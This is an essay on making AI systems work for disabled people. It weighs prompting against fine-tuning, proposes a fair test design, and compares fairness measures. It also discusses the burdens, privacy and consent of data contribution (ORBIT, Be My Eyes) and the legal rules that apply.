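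A model may simulate a person better when the prompt includes an example from them than when it only describes them. Chen cites an earlier study of 40 people with low vision. GPT-4o's agreement with them stayed at 0.59 when the prompt described their vision, but rose to 0.70 when it included one of their own answers. The results for dysarthric speech were similar, in that a clinical profile made little difference but recordings from the speaker helped. The simulation therefore still needs data from disabled people.

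Simulation can be used more modestly, to inspect a design before a study. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes a tool that lets designers examine how their assumptions about neurodivergent users affect a fixed task. The tool does not replace participants or predict what a particular person will do.

### A fair comparison

Moure and colleagues' study of dysarthric speech comes closest to a fair test of prompting against fine-tuning, partly because transcription errors are easy to count. Descriptions are harder to test because no single text is correct, but the same principles apply.

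Suppose a developer wants to know whether a prompt can replace fine-tuning in an app that describes food packets. The developer should test the same model with and without fine-tuning, using both a plain prompt and the best available prompt each time. Comparing the four results would show what each method adds and whether they work better together. The test photographs should come from blind people whose pictures the developer did not use for training or for writing prompts.

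The prompts need as much care as the training. At a minimum, the developer should try a prompt that states who the reader is, one that gives guidelines, and one that includes examples chosen by blind users, then pick the best using a separate set of photographs. If the fine-tuned model learns from blind users' data, the prompt writer should have access to the same data. Otherwise the comparison can't show whether a difference in results comes from the training or from the data.

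Each blind participant should use all four versions, so that a strict rater affects every version equally. Participants who answer questions about the same packet twice will remember their first answers, so the versions should rotate between packets and people. Nobody should know which version they are using, because *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

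Ratings alone are not enough, for the same reason. The main outcome could be the share of questions about cooking times and allergens that participants answer correctly after hearing the description and asking any follow-up questions. Sighted checkers would confirm the correct answers. The developer should also record how long each task took and count confident wrong answers separately from "I don't know", because confident wrong answers are more dangerous.

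The results need a margin of error that covers the choice of both people and photographs. Chen calculates one by repeatedly resampling both. To conclude that prompting can replace training, the developer must also decide in advance how large a loss in score is acceptable. The whole 90% interval for the fine-tuned model's score minus the prompted model's score should lie below that limit.

For example, participants might answer 82% of questions correctly with the fine-tuned model and 80% with the prompted one, with an interval for d from −4 to 8 percentage points. The difference could be due to chance, but if the largest acceptable loss is 5 points, the test has not established that the prompt is good enough. The developer would need more participants or more packets. Results for each participant would also be worth reporting, because the average loss can be small even when the prompt hardly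 works for one person.

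## Who carries the cost of each remedy, and what fairness requires

A test like the one with food packets can show that a prompt works as well as fine-tuning, but its score would be the same whoever wrote the prompt. Blind users benefit without any effort if the developer wrote it, but the app is much less useful if each user has to dictate thirty words before asking for a cooking time.

### Who does the work

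Writing prompts takes time and skill, as the ten-round conversations in *Say It My Way* illustrate. Users may also have to disclose a disability, which can lower the quality of the answer and leaves sensitive information with the company that runs the model. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) gives two reasons for caution about disclosure. In one field experiment, job applications that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity. The paper also describes how students with disabilities sued after ACT, an American testing organisation, passed college applicants' disability information to colleges and sold it to third parties.

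Leaving some of this work to users still makes sense, because they know what they need and can change an instruction immediately. The Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people* describes how Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher, developed nerve damage in her hands in 2015 and could no longer type without pain. She taught herself to code by voice and heavily customised a dictation system called Talon. No company would have trained a model for one programmer's habits. But Saphra already had ten years of coding experience, and she argues that people without technical expertise should be able to customise assistive AI too.

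A built-in prompt moves the work to the developer, who writes it once for everyone. It needs no personal data, takes minutes to change, and can often be reused with the next model after retesting. If a model already has an ability and lacks only the instruction, as with most of the unsupported inferences in Panda and colleagues' audit, it is hard to justify asking disabled people to do more. However, the developer decides what users want and may get it wrong. Letting users see and edit the prompt would help.

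Fine-tuning usually takes the most effort and money. People have to supply data, and the developer has to pay to check the data and train the model. The developer must also repeat the training for each new base model, because LoRA matrices made for one model don't fit another. The data stay useful for longer. Blind people began filming the ORBIT videos in 2020, and researchers used them to test CLIP in 2023 and seven vision-language models in 2025.

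The best reason to accept the burdens of fine-tuning is that some people can't give the prompts they would otherwise need. Someone whose speech a recogniser gets wrong can't correct it with a spoken instruction. A person who needs easy-to-read text may be unable to write instructions for producing it. Fine-tuning lets a limited number of contributors do work that these users could not do for themselves.

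### Three measures of fairness

Whether a remedy is fair depends partly on what one measures. Imagine an app that answers questions about food packets and has thousands of sighted users and 500 blind ones. Each blind user needs 200 correct answers a year. The developer could leave blind users to write their own prompts, add a built-in prompt, or fine-tune the model on photographs taken by blind people. The numbers in this example are invented.

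| Remedy | Correct, sighted users (%) | Correct, blind users (%) | Gap (points) | Seconds per correct answer, sighted users | Seconds per correct answer, blind users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own prompts | 90 | 84 | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Built-in prompt | 92 | 80 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning | 97 | 88 | 9 | 10 | 30 |

With fine-tuning, blind users spend about 30 seconds for each correct answer. About 15 seconds go to using the app, including repeated attempts, and the other 15 are their share of the work of producing the data. This share assumes that 120 blind people each spend 3.5 hours taking photographs, 420 hours in total, and that blind users get 100,000 correct answers in a year. The built-in prompt and fine-tuning also help sighted users, who take blurred photographs too.

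If fairness means equal accuracy, the developer should choose the remedy with the smallest gap between blind and sighted users, which is users' own prompts. This is an odd result, because fine-tuning would give both groups more correct answers. The gap is wider with fine-tuning only because sighted users gain seven points and blind users gain four.

If fairness means the best result for the worst-served group, fine-tuning is the best option, at 88%. The built-in prompt comes closest to fairness if that means equal effort for the same result, because blind users spend 10 seconds longer than sighted users on each correct answer, compared with 20 seconds longer with fine-tuning and 35 with their own prompts. However, this measure of effort assumes that people notice a wrong answer and try again, which blind users often can't do.

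The ranking also depends on how many people use the app. With 50,000 blind users instead of 500, the same 420 hours of photography would add only 0.15 seconds to each answer, and fine-tuning would rank best on effort too. But the 120 contributors would still have spent 3.5 hours each, so a low average can hide the burden on a few people.

No single measure suits every task. Misreading the dose on a medicine packet can do lasting harm, so accuracy for the worst-served group should come first. For choosing a shirt, saving half a minute several times a week may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

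### Small groups in large averages

Suppose that 50 of the 500 blind users also have a hand tremor. Fine-tuning might give them 70% correct answers and the other 450 users 90%, which still averages 88%. The built-in prompt might give the users with a tremor 71%, and their own prompts might give them 75%, because they can tell the app which products are in the cupboard. Users' own prompts would then be best for the worst-served group, even though the averages for all blind users are unchanged. A test with 40 blind participants would include only about four people with a tremor, too few to detect the problem reliably.

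The same thing can happen in training. A model's average error is

E = Σ p_g · e_g

where p_g is a group's share of the data and e_g is the model's error rate for that group. If a group supplies five examples in every thousand, a model could get all five wrong and still be right 99.5% of the time. Matching the data to the population doesn't solve this if the group really makes up 0.5% of the population. Trewin points out that developers often discard unusual data as noise, and cites a 2017 warning by Jutta Treviranus, a professor at OCAD University in Canada, about relying on machine learning for systems that must work for everyone. Training tends to improve results for typical cases at the expense of unusual ones.

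A developer can collect extra data from one group or give its errors more weight, but disability takes too many forms and degrees for anyone to do this for all of them. Even people with the same diagnosis differ. Trewin quotes a saying from the autism community: "When you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism." Conditions also change over time and overlap. Someone who is blind and has dysarthria needs speech recognition and image description to work together, and testing each separately might miss problems that arise when they are combined. *Sharing Practices for Datasets Related to Accessibility and Aging* (2021) found no datasets from deafblind people, although as many as 2.4 million may live in the United States.

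Trewin's hiring example shows how a group total can conceal discrimination. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 are disabled, and an AI system picks 20 for interview. If fairness means selecting both groups at the same rate, one of the 20 should be disabled. But suppose five of the disabled applicants use a screen reader or magnifier, the online test works badly with these tools, and the system penalises slow answers. It could reject all five and still meet the target by choosing another disabled applicant.

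Removing disability from the data wouldn't help those five, because their slow answers would still count against them. Another approach is to check that applicants with similar qualifications get similar results. This doesn't require anyone to disclose a disability, but someone has to define "similar", and a definition that includes the time taken to answer would bring the discrimination back.

Maitreya Shah, a blind lawyer and researcher, called this kind of problem a paradox in an interview with the Harvard Gazette. If developers leave disability data out, their algorithms may discriminate against people who don't fit an idea of what is normal, but if they include it, they still miss many disabled people because datasets divide people into identity categories. A dataset with a category for blindness, for example, may have no place for someone who is blind and has a tremor. Group data can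 still help, since training on recordings from people with dysarthria roughly halved recognition errors for new speakers. But Shah's argument suggests that people whom the group data miss will need ways to adapt the system themselves.

### Who chooses the remedy

Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, argue that comparing outcomes is too narrow an approach to fairness. One of their examples is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. Existing diagnoses are biased by gender and race, so a developer concerned with fairness might collect more varied data. Even if the software then worked equally well for every child, it would strengthen psychiatrists' control over who counts as autistic and could expose children to harmful treatments at a younger age. Shah asks the more basic question of whether autistic people want such tools at all.

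Bennett and Keyes also worry that computer vision for blind people moves judgement from the user to an expensive and opaque device, and makes surveillance technology easier to defend. They conclude that putting fairness at the centre of the discussion is "highly dangerous".

This conclusion seems too strong for the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. Without accuracy comparisons, nobody would know how badly CLIP recognised assistive devices, or that adding blind users' photographs helped. But the criticism is right that all three measures leave out who makes the choices. In the invented example, the developer, not blind users, chose the remedies and the measure. A remedy could therefore score well even if blind users would have rejected it.

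### The work of contributing data

*Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) describes how the research team collected the ORBIT videos. By "disability-first" they mean building a dataset to serve disabled people from the start, instead of adapting a general one later. They first offered each person a £50 shopping voucher for 80 videos, eight of each of ten objects. They hoped for 100 contributors and got 48, only two of whom completed all ten objects. Another 64 people showed interest but recorded nothing, 43 of them after receiving the long instructions.

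The researchers then tested how much of this work was necessary. When they capped the training data at five objects per person, accuracy fell from 46.3% to 41.2%. Six training videos per object worked no better than four. They accepted some loss of accuracy and reduced the request to 35 videos. Researchers seldom have to justify each extra hour they ask of contributors, and checks like this would make that easier.

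For the next round, the team offered a £25 donation to charity instead of a voucher, and several contributors complained that they wanted to be paid themselves. In the round after that, a charity paid about £25 to each person who finished. The average number of videos per contributor rose from 20 to 31, but the charity also provided technical help, so the money may not explain the increase.

*The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for 12 blind and low-vision people in India, who spent an average of 3.5 hours on it. They could choose 500 rupees (about £5) or six months' use of an app feature that finds lost objects. The money is roughly a third of a median Indian household's daily income. The researchers interviewed two of the three people who had access to the feature, and neither had used it.

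There was good reason to collect data in India. The original app ran only on Apple devices, while more than 90% of smartphone users in India have Android. The objects in the Indian data also include steel drinking glasses and a rolling pin that its owner labelled "belan", the Hindi word. But 11 of the 12 contributors lived in large, well-developed cities, so people elsewhere in India may still be underrepresented. The study also did not test whether the contributors' videos improve recognition.

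### Privacy and later use

Blind contributors often can't check what their photographs show. To protect them, a member of the ORBIT team watched every video, at about 100 an hour. If a video showed a face in the background or a name on a card, the contributor usually had to film it again. The Indian project instead blurred personal details in 68 videos and discarded only one. This put more of the work on the researchers, although they still asked for new recordings in the worst cases.

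Personal information appeared in 6.5% of the Indian project's frames of cluttered scenes and 2.75% of its frames showing an object by itself. Models most need to improve on cluttered scenes, so the most useful pictures also pose the greatest risk to privacy.

Removing names and faces may not stop people from being recognised. Kamikubo, Lee and Kacorri (2023), in *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets*, interviewed 13 blind people who had each taken about 220 photographs of objects, mostly at home, for another study. They asked participants to imagine that a publication described someone as a man of about 40 with a guide dog, and that an acquaintance recognised him from his T-shirts. Ten had little or no concern about this. Four of those ten found it hard to imagine what could go wrong, because they didn't regard photographs of everyday objects as personal data.

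Participants' willingness to share depended heavily on the picture and the recipient. On a scale from 1 to 7, median comfort was 6 for sharing data with a public university, 4 for a large technology company and 3 for a small start-up. For photographs of medication, median comfort was 3 if anyone could download them and only 4 if each user needed approval. A single consent form for all data and purposes can't reflect these differences. These participants may have been more trusting than most, since some might have taken part in the university's earlier studies. Kamikubo and colleagues cite other research in which people with less visible conditions, such as ADHD, were more worried about disclosure.

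Nine of the 13 wanted to limit what others could do with their data. One pointed out that under a research-only rule, developers would have to start collecting again once they had a product to sell. Blind people would then have to do the same work twice.

Consent is also difficult to withdraw. A researcher can delete a video from a dataset, but this does not delete copies that others have downloaded or remove what a model has already learned from the video. Contributors therefore need most of their control before the data is released. *AccessShare* (2024) explores how blind people could inspect the data they contribute, and *Terms of Care* (2026) examines licences for datasets from three communities of people with dwarfism or vision impairments. The risks include AI-generated accounts that impersonate and sexualise disabled people. Prohibiting such uses in a licence does not prevent them,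 so somebody must have the money and authority to enforce it.

### Be My Eyes' video agreements

Some companies already have large amounts of data from disabled people. Be My Eyes runs a free service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. In October 2024, it announced that it would provide videos from its platform to Microsoft for training AI models (Be My Eyes, 2024). The agreement excludes pictures and answers from Be My AI, the company's AI assistant, and prohibits marketing and any other use besides training. Microsoft's *Disability data* (2024) gives transparency and user control as its guiding principles.

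This arrangement has an advantage over ORBIT's because nobody has to film anything extra. The videos show what people need help with in daily life. Be My Eyes also had about 700,000 blind and low-vision users, while ORBIT struggled to recruit a hundred contributors.

Consent is the weak point, because users' videos are available for AI training unless they opt out, and someone who calls for help with a letter may not be thinking about that. Be My Eyes promises to remove personal information from the videos' metadata, the data stored alongside the pictures, but its announcement doesn't mention blurring personal details in the pictures themselves, such as a name on an envelope. It also doesn't mention paying users.

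Be My Eyes (2026) has since announced a similar agreement with Meta. Meta will use the videos to make its AI glasses more accessible and to improve its models on general tasks. Users who opt out keep full access to the app, so they don't have to give up their data to get help. Users may not object to the wider use. Eleven of the 13 people Kamikubo and colleagues interviewed became more willing to share when they heard that their data might help everyone. But Meta also stands to profit from improving its products, and neither announcement includes a way for users to share in the profits or decide which uses to allow. Asking people to opt in, with payment or a vote on new uses, would be fairer, though it would probably produce fewer videos.

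### Binding and voluntary rules

Few rules directly address how well AI must work for disabled people.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | Binds countries that have ratified it | Accessible technology, reasonable accommodation, privacy and consultation with disabled people |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law, but most duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Sufficiently representative data, appropriate accuracy and accessibility |
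| UK Equality Act 2010 | Binding on employers, service providers and others | No unjustified indirect discrimination, and reasonable adjustments |
| Canada's CAN-ASC-6.2:2025 | Voluntary | Adequate representation in training data, comparable performance and separate results for disabled people |

The 2006 UN convention obliges governments to act, and its main effect is on national laws. A blind person therefore can't normally use it alone to sue an app developer. It also sets no standard for training data or accuracy.

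The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating the data. Datasets for high-risk systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the people the system is intended to be used on. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An ordinary app that describes photographs would probably not count as high-risk even then. Companies that make general-purpose models must already publish a summary of their training data, but don't have to report how well it represents disabled people. The Act already bans AI that exploits a person's disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm.

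Equality law may matter more for everyday services. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, explain that under UK law, a practice that applies to everyone can be indirect discrimination if it puts disabled people at a disadvantage. The claimant doesn't have to explain why it has this effect, which helps when nobody can say why a model fails. The organisation can defend the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

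UK law treats disability differently from characteristics such as race, because organisations have a duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. If a bank's telephone system can't recognise the speech of a customer with dysarthria, the bank might have to offer text chat or a human adviser, but not necessarily fine-tune the speech recogniser. The Equality Act doesn't allow the bank to charge the customer for the adjustment, although the customer may still spend time asking for it. Individuals usually have to enforce the duty themselves by bringing a case and risking the legal costs. Binns and Kirkham point out that data protection law may restrict the use of someone's disability status in an automated decision, while equality law may in practice require it.

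Canada's standard is the most specific of the four. *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Accessibility Standards Canada, 2025) covers synthetic data that fail to reflect disabled people's experiences, fair pay for disabled people who test systems, and the right to withdraw consent without penalty. Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote it. The standard defines "statistical discrimination" as harm to people far from the average that persists even when the data represent them proportionally. To address this, it requires informed consent and an equivalent alternative, such as a human decision, before AI helps make a decision about a disabled person.

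Some of its requirements are hard to apply. Systems must perform "comparably" for disabled people, but it doesn't say how large a gap is acceptable, so it is unclear whether a gap between 97% and 88% would pass. The committee avoided precise technical limits because disabled people's needs vary and AI changes quickly. Organisations must also make re-identification impossible, although a note in the document warns that disability data are highly distinctive and easy to re-identify. For a rare condition, the only way to comply might be to withhold the data.

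Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce the standard, but a law or contract could make it binding. The Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University similarly wants buyers of AI systems to make coverage of minority languages and sign languages a condition of purchase. A hospital could then refuse to buy a system that didn't work for its deaf patients, without waiting for one of them to sue.
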